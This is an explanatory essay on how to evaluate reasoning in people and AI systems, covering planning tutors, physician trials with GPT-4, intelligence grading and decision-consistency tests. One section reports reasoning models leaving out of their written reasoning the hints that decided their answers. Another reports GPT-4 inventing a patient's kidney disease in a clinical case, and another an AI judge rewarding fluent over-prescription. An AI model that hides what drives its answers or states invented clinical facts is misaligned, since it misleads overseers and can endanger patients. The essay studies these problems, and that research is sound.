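### Flowcharts and written advice

In a study by Skirzyński and colleagues, participants helped a monkey climb a tree-shaped map with 12 locations and six routes. Each click to reveal a location's value cost $1. The researchers computed the best strategy, used an algorithm called AI-Interpret to find a simpler approximation, and turned that into a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. On the version of the map where the final locations varied most, the flowchart's strategy was to reveal final locations until one showed the highest possible value, +48, and then move. It scored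 an average of 39.17 points a round, slightly below the best strategy's 39.97.

In three experiments, some people had the flowchart beside the map and others had no help. These are the medians:

| Where the rewards varied most | People without and with flowchart | Click agreement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the route | 78 and 79 | 46.6% → 74.1% | 33.25 → 36.80 |
| At the start of the route | 70 and 76 | 44.7% → 65.7% | 22.85 → 24.45 (not significant) |
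| The same throughout | 60 and 59 | 33.5% → 54.0% | 4.00 → 6.20 |

The second experiment shows why the two measures need to be separate. Agreement rose by 21 points, but the small gain in score could easily be due to chance. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that people tend to look at the nearest rewards first anyway, which is the right strategy on that map.

Some of the rise in agreement may also be due to incentives, since the groups with flowcharts earned a bonus for following them, while the control groups earned one for their scores. The gains in score are more convincing because the flowchart groups scored higher even though only the control groups were paid for their scores.

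A fourth experiment, with 440 people, compared the flowcharts with feedback after each round. The median expected score was 20.10 with a flowchart and 14.25 with feedback. But the feedback was poor, because it penalized bad luck as well as bad planning. People learned whether their first move was on the route that turned out best, and had to wait longer the more reward they had missed, though this depended on rewards they had never seen.

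Using a flowchart is also tedious, because the person has to think of a click and then check whether the flowchart permits it. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) developed software that turns a strategy into written steps. They reworded the strategy for the tree whose final rewards varied most to fit two everyday problems. In one, people planned a road trip and paid $10 to look up each hotel price. In the other, they chose among three mortgages and could look up three interest rates for free. In both, the advice was to look at the most distant consequences first and stop after finding the best possible value.

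Of the 109 people analyzed, 55 saw the advice and could ignore it. They chose the cheapest mortgage 80.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the others, and their average agreement with the recommended strategy was 82.9%, compared with 50.4%. On the road trip, they scored an average of 276.3, compared with 237.4 for the others, and their agreement was 49.8%, compared with 27.9%. The advice stayed on screen throughout, so the experiment shows that people can use it but not whether they would still plan better once it was removed.

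### Training people to plan alone

Tutors are meant to teach people a skill they can use later. According to Becker and colleagues, the earliest tutor of this kind praised people for each click that matched the best strategy and made them wait after a poor one, with longer waits for worse clicks. The feedback depended on how good each click was given what the person knew at the time. People trained this way also planned better on a different map. Consul and colleagues report that, in earlier research, watching demonstrations of the best clicks worked as well as feedback.

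These early results came from small maps. Consul and colleagues wanted to teach planning on much larger ones, where earlier methods took too long to compute a strategy. Their algorithm splits the problem into choosing a destination and then planning how to reach it.

In the experiment, 168 people planned flights to one of ten destinations, four to six steps away. People who had watched ten demonstrations of the new strategy averaged 204 points a round, compared with 177 for people who had only practiced. A feedback tutor that trained people on a three-step map did not help, and those people averaged 167. People who watched demonstrations on a map with two destinations did no better than the practice group either. These results are good evidence that training on a small map may not carry over to a large one, but they don't allow a fair comparison of demonstrations with feedback, because the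 feedback group trained on a smaller map.

**A map with a hidden disaster.** In a second experiment, with 169 people analyzed, every route to a given destination passed through one location with a 10% chance of a 1,500-point loss. A click cost 10. The destinations were worth 50 on average and the danger cost 150 on average, so a person who clicked on nothing could expect −100. Now suppose they check the dangerous location on one route. There is a 90% chance that it is clear, which makes the route worth 50, and a 10% chance that they must switch to another route worth −100. Their expected score is

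0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−100) − 10 = 25.

One well-chosen click therefore improves the expected score by 125 points. The results were:

| Training | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 42 | −103 |
| Feedback on a three-step map | 43 | −108 |
| Demonstrations that never changed destination | 39 | −94 |
| Demonstrations that changed destination when necessary | 45 | −27 |

The first three groups scored about what they would have by choosing a route without clicking. The last group did significantly better, but still scored far below the 25 points available from checking one danger per round. The algorithm averaged 51 points. The demonstrations helped, but many people evidently had not understood which click mattered.

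**A map with unreliable information.** Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2024), in *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments*, made each click return only a noisy estimate, so that people might want to check the same location again. Their algorithm approximates the value of a click as the chance that it will change the best route, times the average improvement if it does, minus the fee. The tutor began with maps of 8 locations and a choice between two clicks, and worked up to the full map of 60 airports. A control group had a similar tutor that offered random clicks and demonstrated random strategies, and another practiced alone. The researchers recruited 330 people, excluded 37 and tested the rest for ten rounds without help:

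| Training | Median expected score | Median click agreement | People who planned back from the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 22.67 | 32% | 71% |
| Tutor with random clicks | 14.11 | 25% | 43% |
| Practice only | 11.46 | 12% | 16% |

The algorithm had a median score of 22.41. The people it trained scored about as well on the same maps, but only about a third of their clicks matched the algorithm's. An evaluator who looked only at click agreement would have concluded that the tutor had largely failed.

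The explanation is that most of their departures from the strategy lost few points. The most common, in 69% of test rounds, was gathering too much information about destinations. Each click deducted only about 0.05 points, while the destinations' values had a standard deviation of 20. People who practiced alone usually started with locations near the beginning of the route, which mattered least, and that mistake lost more points.

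This doesn't prove that people equaled the algorithm. Scores varied widely, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The tutor also taught an early version of the strategy, and a later one scored 5.61 points higher on average in simulations. But the tutor's advantage over both control groups was large and statistically significant, even though participants had to plan without its help during the test.

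### Clicks without reasons

People can leave an excellent record of planning without knowing that they are planning. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues gave 42 people a map on which colors marked the properties of each location. They told people which colors to click, but not that the numbers underneath were rewards, and nobody chose a route. The 21 people who got the instructions as written steps had an average click agreement of 85%, and their clicks would have earned an expected 6.6 points a round. The 21 who got a flowchart had 69% and 5.5 points. In an earlier study, 60 people who tried to maximize their scores without help had 31% and 4.2 points.

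Both measures therefore cannot distinguish understanding from obedience when people have instructions in front of them. Becker and colleagues acknowledge the same doubt about the mortgage and road-trip results, where people may have understood why the advice made sense or simply followed it. Testing people without the advice would help, and changing the map would help more. If the nearest rewards vary most on the new map, someone who has learned to look at the farthest locations first will do badly, while someone who has understood that they should look where rewards vary most will start with the nearest.

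A click also doesn't show that the person used the information. The expected score in the flowchart experiments assumed people would take the best route they had revealed, so someone who opened all the right locations and then chose a route at random would not have scored lower on either measure. Heindrich and colleagues avoid this by scoring the route the person took, as Consul and colleagues did on the map with the hidden disaster. Even then, a person may have picked the right route for a bad reason.

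Recording how people gather information can change how they do it. Glancing at a printed price takes almost no effort, but opening a box takes a deliberate movement, and Mouselab-MDP adds a fee. People may therefore look at fewer facts or search in a more orderly way than they otherwise would. Results from these maps apply best to problems where information also takes effort or money to get in real life, such as choosing medical tests.

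Asking people for their reasons fills some of the gap. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people use chatbots for their own tasks and note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. Three leading language models then tried to infer the reasons from the conversations. Another model rated how well their guesses matched what people had written, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.93, slightly below the score for partial overlap. Reasons are probably even harder to infer from clicks, which contain much less information than messages. But Jin and colleagues warn that expecting to write down their thoughts may change how people think, and that people can report only the reasons they are aware of.

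### Written reasoning in AI systems

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may supply reasons that a record of clicks lacks, but it may also leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

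Written reasoning can still affect the choice. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied a small DeepSeek model in 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. They interrupted the model after each sentence of its reasoning and measured what it would choose at that point. Against an opponent that always cooperated, where defecting pays best, the probability of the best move rose from 27% before any reasoning to 83% at the end. Against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, where cooperating pays best, that probability fell from 71% to 35%. In nearly all the rounds where the model ended up wrong about this second opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned that conclusion.

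Tirapongprasert and colleagues also removed sentences one at a time and found that some strongly affected what the model was likely to write later. The reasoning was therefore not just made up after the decision, but it was incomplete. Using a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, they found the idea of exploitation 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model first wrote about it. Most of the recurring ideas they found this way never appeared in that round's written reasoning.

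Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test whether removing these hidden ideas would change the choice, so the ideas may not have influenced it. The results also come from one model and one game, and larger models may differ. Still, an evaluator shouldn't grade an AI system's decision on its written reasoning alone. Changing a fact or deleting a reasoning step, then checking whether the answer changes, gives better evidence of what the answer depends on. Changing facts can sometimes reveal a reason that the model never wrote down, as the experiment with hints did, but deleting steps can't.

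## Physicians and intelligence analysts: grading the reasoning itself

Medical schools and intelligence agencies have long graded people's written reasoning. A grader reads what someone wrote about a case and awards points for what a good reasoner would include. This removes some of the luck, because a sensible argument can earn credit even if its conclusion proves wrong. It also works when nobody knows the right answer yet. But a grader may mistake a full, well-written answer for a well-reasoned one.

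### A grid for diagnostic reasoning

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of this kind, run in late 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use either their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, or those resources plus GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. The physicians received all the findings at the start and did not have to decide which tests to order.

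For each case, the physician filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders did not know who had used GPT-4. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the grid and give its total as 19 points, four of them for the final diagnosis and next steps. That implies this division:

| Part of the grid | Most points |
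|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses, 1 point for each plausible one | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis, 0 to 2 points per diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis, 0 to 2 points per diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis (2 for the best answer, 1 for a plausible or too general one) | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Suppose one physician recognizes the disease at once, lists only that diagnosis, gives the findings that support it, and orders the right tests. She gets 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 points, or 37%. Another physician chooses the wrong one of three plausible diagnoses but fills in every other box correctly. He gets 18 points, or 95%. His high score is reasonable if the evidence left the three diagnoses nearly tied, because his mistake was then mostly bad luck. But the first physician may have considered and rejected the alternatives without writing them down.

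The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the gap was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), or about 0.4 of a point on the grid. The trial rules out an average gain of much more than 1.5 grid points. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, but this was based on only 18 answers, three for each case, and the confidence interval for its lead over the physicians without it was 2 to 30 percentage points. The model was probably better at filling in the grid, but the trial does not show by how much.

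Goh and colleagues report two measures of the grid's reliability. *Kappa* measures how far graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two graders would agree half the time by chance and in fact agree 83% of the time, kappa is 0.33/0.5 = 0.66. That was the figure in this trial, though Goh and colleagues used a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses. Researchers usually call this substantial agreement. When two graders differed by more than 10% of the final score, they met to seek consensus.

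*Cronbach's alpha* measures whether the parts of a test rise and fall together:

α = [*k*/(*k* − 1)] × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σ²),

where *k* is the number of parts, σᵢ² is the variance of part *i* and σ² is the variance of the total. If the parts are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the variances of the parts and alpha is 0. If they all move together, it approaches 1. Here it was 0.64, which is modest, and it rose to 0.67 when Goh and colleagues left out the final diagnosis. A part that moved with the others would normally lower alpha when removed. The rise suggests that people who filled in the rest of the grid well were only slightly more likely to reach the right diagnosis.

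Neither number shows that the grid measures reasoning. Graders who all gave points for neat handwriting could agree perfectly.

### Reasoning or complete writing

The grid gives 0 for both wrong and blank entries, so filling every box can't lower the score and may raise it. GPT-4 fills every box in seconds, while a physician with ten minutes per case has to type each entry. The model's lead of 16 percentage points is about 3 points on the grid, which a physician could lose by leaving two boxes of evidence empty. To tell whether physicians lacked knowledge or just didn't write it down, one would have to count blank and wrong entries separately.

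The same team also tested *management reasoning*, which means choosing tests and treatments when several courses are defensible. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through up to five cases that unfolded in stages. A panel of five experts had written a scoring rubric for each case. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, and those without it averaged 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. Agreement between graders, measured by kappa, was 0.80 overall but 0.58 on one case.

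An early version of *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) conceded that the physicians with GPT-4 might have scored better only because they wrote more. In the published version's test of this, longer answers did score higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters, and adjusting for length cut the advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7). These figures imply that answers written with GPT-4 were about 900 characters longer.

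The 2.8 points removed by adjusting for length may include better reasoning, and the remaining 3.7 may include an effect of format. If GPT-4 reminds a physician to check the patient's thyroid, the answer becomes both longer and better, so the adjustment removes some of the real improvement. Answers of equal length can still differ in format, and GPT-4 tends to write in lists of considerations, as the experts did in their scoring sheets.

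The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* prints one case in full, with its 23-point scoring sheet. A 72-year-old woman has several short episodes of an irregular heartbeat after emergency gallbladder surgery. The main decision is whether to start a full dose of blood thinners, which would lower her risk of a stroke but could cause bleeding. Deciding to start them earns 2 points. Most of the other points are for mentioning things such as the patient's preferences (2), a named score for stroke risk (2, or 1 for listing only a couple of its components) and the cost of a heart monitor (1).

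One physician scored 21 by recommending blood thinners and discussing the matter at length. Another, who scored 8, advised against them for the moment because the surgery was recent and the episodes were short, and suggested a heart monitor and an early visit to a cardiologist. The decision itself accounts for at most 2 of the 13 points between them, and even those 2 are debatable because the team had chosen cases without clear right answers.

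GPT-4 answered this case too. It was prompted to answer yes-or-no questions directly, but on blood thinners it replied that a definitive recommendation was difficult. It also justified its choice of drug by citing the patient's stage II kidney disease, which appears nowhere in the case. The scoring sheet has no deduction for invented facts, and on a plain reading of it, the answer still earns about 15 of the 23 points, nearly twice as many as the physician who made a decision and gave a reason.

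The team had the answers rated separately for possible harm. With GPT-4, 4.2% of answers had a high likelihood of harm and 7.7% could have caused severe harm, compared with 2.9% and 7.5% without it. So there is no sign that the higher scores came with many more dangerous answers, although differences this small would be hard to detect in about 375 cases.

The physicians with GPT-4 probably did give somewhat better answers. But the scores can't show whether a physician thought of more or copied more, and in either case some of the points raised may make no difference to what happens to the patient. A fairer scoring sheet would deduct points for wrong or invented statements and give more weight to the decision. Someone could also rewrite each answer in a standard short form before graders score it.

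### Trials since 2024

Everett and colleagues used the same cases and grid to test a better way of working with the model. They gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to assess each case itself, compare its assessment with the physician's, and comment on where they disagreed. Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75%, then 82% after consulting it. The AI alone scored a little under 90%.

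Some or all of the gain from 75% to 82% may have come from physicians reviewing their own answers rather than from the AI. The comparison also favors the AI because it offered five diagnoses and seven next steps when the grid asked for three of each, which gave physicians plenty of material to fill empty boxes.

But completeness does not seem to explain the whole gain. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps, worth up to four points, rose by 14.9%, or about 0.6 of a point, while the total score rose by about 1.3 points. Nearly half the improvement therefore came from a fifth of the grid, the part closest to a decision. The score on this part rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12.

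Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's second opinion was often not independent. Its supposedly separate analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had seen the physician's answer, but only 3% when it had not and was compared with a physician working on the same case. A physician could easily mistake the AI's repetition of their own diagnoses for confirmation.

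A trial in Pakistan found a much larger effect. According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran it, 58 physicians completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Those then given access to GPT-4o averaged 71% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with conventional online resources averaged 43%. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a scoring sheet much like Goh's, covering possible diagnoses, evidence for and against, and next steps. Both groups were trained, so the trial shows only what access to the model added for trained physicians, not whether training explains the difference from Goh's result. The physicians without AI also scored far lower than those in the US trial, which left more room to improve. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, overlooks this trial when describing Goh's as the only randomized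 trial of open-ended diagnosis.

Another trial in Pakistan tested the effect of wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* covers 44 physicians with the same amount of training. The researchers planted serious errors in the AI suggestions for half of one group's cases and for none of the other group's. NEJM Clinician reports that the errors significantly lowered scores, even though consulting the AI was optional and only about 70% of participants did so. The average therefore understates the effect on those who consulted it.

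This design is also a good test of the scoring. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, describes a scoring sheet made to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong advice. Both groups had equally fluent help, so a sheet that measured only fullness and polish would have given them similar scores. The difference in their scores shows that the sheet responded to content.

Some researchers ask experts which answer they prefer. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which specialists compared assessments of complex heart cases without knowing their source. The specialists preferred those written with help from AMIE, a medical AI system, 46.7% of the time and those by cardiologists alone 32.7%. Blinding removes prejudice for or against AI but does not stop a specialist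 from preferring the more polished text.

### When another AI does the grading

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model grade the answers. Fluent writing may influence a model even more than it influences an expert. Atkinson (2026) tested this on advice to university tutors in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*. Several systems read the records of 800 students and recommended either an action for each student, such as a call from a tutor, or no action. An AI judge then scored the advice.

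Atkinson concludes that the judge rewarded fluent over-prescription, meaning well-written advice to intervene with students who needed no help. The top-scoring system made mostly good decisions, so the results support only the narrower claim that the prose affected the scores. The best evidence comes from two systems that used the same program to make every decision and differed only in the language model that wrote the explanation. They scored 0.849 and 0.918, a difference due to the prose alone. In another comparison, the judge gave a higher score to a system that matched the reference decisions 48–61% of the time (0.818) than to one that matched them 63–67% of the time (0.743).

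One reason for caution is that Atkinson's company sells a competing approach. Another is that the paper gives two conflicting sets of scores, although these two comparisons come out the same way in both. The reference decisions also depend on how each student's course turned out, so they contain hindsight. This weakens any claim about which system decided better, but it does not affect the comparison between the two systems with identical decisions.

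Agha and colleagues have published a plan for a grading method that is less prone to these problems. It uses a *behaviorally anchored rating scale*, which describes what a grader should see at each level, so that the grader matches the answer to a description instead of relying on a general impression. Their scale has 13 items in four areas: gathering data, interpreting it, managing the patient, and reflecting on one's own reasoning. Graders score each item from 1 to 3, average the items in each area, and add the four averages, so totals run from 4 to 12.

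Clinicians checked that the descriptions did not reward style or length. Human examiners will first grade 180 AI answers to five cases, along with answers from students and experts. AI judges will grade the same AI answers, but no model will judge answers from its own family. The AI judges will then grade 3,600 more answers, but only on items where their agreement with the humans reaches a weighted kappa of at least 0.60. That is a demanding standard, since human graders using the scale's predecessor reached only 0.56. Agha and colleagues expect results in winter 2027.

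The plan handles biased judges well but rehearsed answers less well. One graded item is awareness of cognitive bias, and a model could learn to add a warning about fixing on an early diagnosis to everything it writes. The grader sees only the model's written reasoning, which can leave out what determined its answer. The researchers also dropped two of their seven cases because the experts could not agree on an ideal answer. This makes grading fairer but removes the kind of case where good judgement matters most.

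Their main check on the scale is whether experts outscore senior students and senior students outscore juniors. This result would show that scores rise with training, but not that higher scorers make better decisions than others with the same training.

### Grading intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts assess questions such as whether a country is hiding a weapons program. The answer may come years later or never, so agencies have a strong reason to grade the reasoning. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, the US Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised it in 2015. It sets nine standards for analysis, including describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternatives and arguing logically.

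One of the nine standards is that judgements should be accurate, but a grader can't check this when the report is new. A report can meet the other eight and still be wrong.

*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether graders can apply the standards consistently. Fifteen people graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a scoring sheet based on the directive. Although they had trained and practised grading to a common standard, the reliability of a single grader was poor. The reliability of several graders' average score was good to excellent, and the paper recommends at least three graders per report.

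Averaging helps because the graders' individual quirks partly cancel. If one grader has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* similar graders has a reliability of

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

With *r* = 0.4, for example, averaging three graders' scores gives a reliability of 0.67, and averaging six gives 0.8. But averaging cannot remove a preference that all the graders share. If they all give higher marks to confident, tidy prose, adding graders makes the average a more precise measure of that style.

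### Structured techniques put to the test

Agencies also teach *structured analytic techniques*, set procedures meant to counter common errors. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. This should reduce *confirmation bias*, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes.

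A simple count can mislead, however. Suppose explanations A and B start out equally likely. Three reports count mildly against A, each having a 40% chance of appearing if A is true and 50% if B is true. One report counts strongly against B, with an 80% chance of appearing if A is true and 10% if B is true. A has three marks against it and B has one, so the count favors B. But if the reports are independent, the odds are (0.4/0.5)³ × (0.8/0.1), or about 4 to 1 in favor of A. Heuer advised analysts to consider how well each item distinguishes between explanations, but the table does not calculate this.

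Experiments have given the technique little support:

- Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that it reduced confirmation bias, but only in people without professional experience of analysis.
- Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the technique with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate.
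- Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, gave 50 analysts a problem for which the right probabilities were known. Those using the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, and the technique may have increased inconsistency and error.
- Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of Probability Judgments from Uncertain Evidence*, tested 227 people with unreliable evidence, which is closer to real intelligence work. The technique did not make their probabilities more coherent.

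The 2018 result is the most instructive for grading reasoning because the trained analysts handled the evidence better, which a grader would have approved of, but still reached slightly worse answers. Mandel and colleagues cut the average error by 61% without changing the written reasoning. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts.

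These were short exercises with probabilities, and most of the users were beginners. The technique might do more for an analyst who spends weeks on a question, which is a reason to test it on that kind of work. Agencies taught it for decades before anyone had good evidence that it worked.

### AI comments on draft reports

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up a program called REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) to build software that comments on an analyst's draft. The software is meant to work like a grammar checker, pointing out relevant evidence the analyst has missed and strengths and weaknesses in the argument. The analyst still writes the report and decides which comments to accept.

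The program's stated goal is for the comments to help analysts substantially improve the evidence and reasoning in their reports. An evaluation should therefore measure the quality of the finished reports rather than how sensible the comments look. A fair test would randomly choose which analysts receive the comments, give the others the same extra time without them, and have several graders score the final reports without knowing which analysts had the comments. No results from the program appear to be public.

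Even a clear improvement in grades could be hard to interpret. If developers build the software to spot departures from Directive 203 and graders then apply Directive 203, reports will almost automatically score higher. A comment such as "consider an alternative explanation" can prompt an analyst to rethink the question or to add a paragraph that changes nothing, and either response would satisfy the standard. Similarly, Go players who copy an engine's moves get full marks when the same engine is used to grade them.

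### Approved reasoning and accurate reasoning

The main objection to all these methods is that graders may approve of reasoning that does not lead to accurate conclusions. A single wrong conclusion does not prove this, but people who reason well should be right more often over many cases. If grades do not predict accuracy at all over many cases, the graders are measuring something other than the quality of reasoning.

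Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Forecasting Rationales Reveal About Thinking Patterns of Top Geopolitical Forecasters?*, used software to analyze the explanations people wrote for their forecasts. The best forecasters were more likely to compare the event with similar past ones and to weigh conflicting views against each other. Training that improved accuracy also made people's explanations more like theirs. This is encouraging, because it means written reasoning can contain real signs of accuracy. It doesn't follow that adding such sentences to a report makes its forecasts better, or that the features graders like are the ones that accompany accuracy.

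Researchers could grade intelligence reports when analysts write them and score their forecasts years later. The directive ties words to numbers ("likely" means 55–80%), so researchers can score many judgements as probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very good overall, though somewhat underconfident. If independent graders had also marked those reports for reasoning, researchers could easily have compared the quality of the reasoning with the accuracy of the forecasts.

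Such a study would need reliable measures of both reasoning and accuracy, because noise in either one shrinks the correlation that researchers can expect to observe. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between good reasoning and accuracy is 0.5, one grader has a reliability of 0.4, and a score based on a single forecast has a reliability of 0.1. The expected correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.1, and researchers would need about 780 reports for an 80% chance of detecting it. With three graders and ten independent forecasts per report, the expected correlation rises to 0.3 and about 90 reports are enough. If a small study with one grader found no relationship, that would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

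The correct diagnoses in the physician trials are already known, so the trials could test whether the 15 points for possible diagnoses and evidence predict a correct final diagnosis among physicians with similar experience working on the same case. The small rise in alpha suggests a weak link, but it isn't strong evidence.

A correlation still would not show that improving someone's written reasoning makes them more accurate, since able people may both write and judge well. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without an AI tool that comments on their reasoning, then grade their reasoning and score the accuracy of their probabilities on new cases. If the tool raised grades but not accuracy, people would have learned from it to write what graders approve of.

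## Insurance claims: testing choices that have no answer key

An insurer's triage desk decides which claims need a specialist. The insurer may not learn for years whether a claim was expensive, and the result may depend a lot on luck. Experienced adjusters could write an answer key, a list of the choices that count as correct, but their time is expensive and they may disagree. In *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Helzner (2026) uses this example to argue that evaluators should also test whether a system's choices are consistent with one another. The consistency checks on forecasts do this for probabilities, and Helzner (2026) does it for choices in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*.

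### The decider's own beliefs and aims

Helzner uses *subjective expected utility* as the standard. Under this standard, a decider assigns each possible consequence of an option a probability and a number, called a *utility*, for how good it would be. The decider then picks the option with the highest average utility. The calculation is the same as for expected payoff, but it uses the decider's own probabilities and utilities.

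The theory requires one set of beliefs and one set of utilities to explain all of a person's choices, but it doesn't dictate what those beliefs or utilities should be. This rules out, for example, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with those preferences would pay a small fee for each swap and end up back where they started, with less money. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out four conditions of this kind for gambles with known probabilities. If a person's preferences meet all four, some set of utilities explains them.

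In Helzner's claims task, a language model picks one claim from a short list to forward for investigation. Neither, one or both of two investigators may then agree that the claim deserved it. Suppose a model has these beliefs and utilities:

| | Neither agrees (utility 0) | One agrees (utility 0.5) | Both agree (utility 1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.65 |
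| Claim B | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.45 |

A perfect maximizer would always forward claim A. Real deciders vary, and as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out, variation is not irrational in itself, so an evaluator needs a model of how much to expect. Helzner uses the *softmax rule*, under which the probability of choosing A over B is

exp(α*U*ᴬ) / [exp(α*U*ᴬ) + exp(α*U*ᴮ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−α(*U*ᴬ − *U*ᴮ))],

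where *U* is expected utility and α is the decider's *sensitivity* to it. At α = 0 the decider chooses at random. Here is how often the better claim wins at three higher values, for the pair above and for a pair that is nearly tied:

| Sensitivity α | Expected utilities 0.20 apart | Expected utilities 0.02 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 88% | 55% |
| 50 | 99.995% | 73% |

At high sensitivity, nearly all the remaining mistakes are between options that are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. A simple count would give every mistake the same weight.

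### Why the choices don't reveal the beliefs

Suppose a second model assigns a utility of 0.8 to the case where one investigator agrees. It assigns the three results probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% for claim A, and 45%, 50% and 5% for claim B. The expected utilities are again 0.65 and 0.45, so the two models choose A equally often at any given sensitivity. But the first model assigns a 50% probability to both investigators agreeing about claim A, while the second assigns 25%. An observer can't tell from their choices between these claims which model holds which beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the same point about medical diagnosis, where one choice can fit different losses if the beliefs also differ.

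Sensitivity (α) is easier to estimate because it depends on the expected utilities, not on how beliefs and utilities combine to produce them. But the choices depend only on α multiplied by the difference in expected utility, so a sensitivity of 10 with a difference of 0.2 produces the same choices as a sensitivity of 20 with a difference of 0.1. Helzner deals with this by setting the worst consequence at 0 and the best at 1, and by starting from assumptions about which values are plausible. In 50 simulations with a known sensitivity, the 90% interval contained the true value 45 times, while the estimates of beliefs and utilities remained vague. No theorem guarantees this result, so Helzner limits it to these particular assumptions and tasks.

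In simulations with 50 choices, replacing half of them with gambles that had stated probabilities narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8%. Such gambles ought to help, because the utilities can be calculated from them without estimating beliefs. In theory, enough varied gambles would determine the utilities exactly.

### Two models and two tasks

Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024 that newer ones have since overtaken. One task used 30 insurance claims. The other used 30 gambles on urns that paid $0 to $3, some with unclear contents, in the style of the economist Daniel Ellsberg. The model first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then chose from lists of two to four. Helzner collected about 300 choices at each of five settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. A higher temperature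 should make choices less consistent, so a useful measure of sensitivity should fall as the temperature rises.

| | Change in α per unit of temperature, claims (90% interval) | Change in α per unit of temperature, urns (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

The method detected a decline in GPT-4o's sensitivity in both tasks. In the urn task, estimated sensitivity fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. For two gambles 0.02 apart, that drop would reduce how often GPT-4o chose the better one from 90% to 74%.

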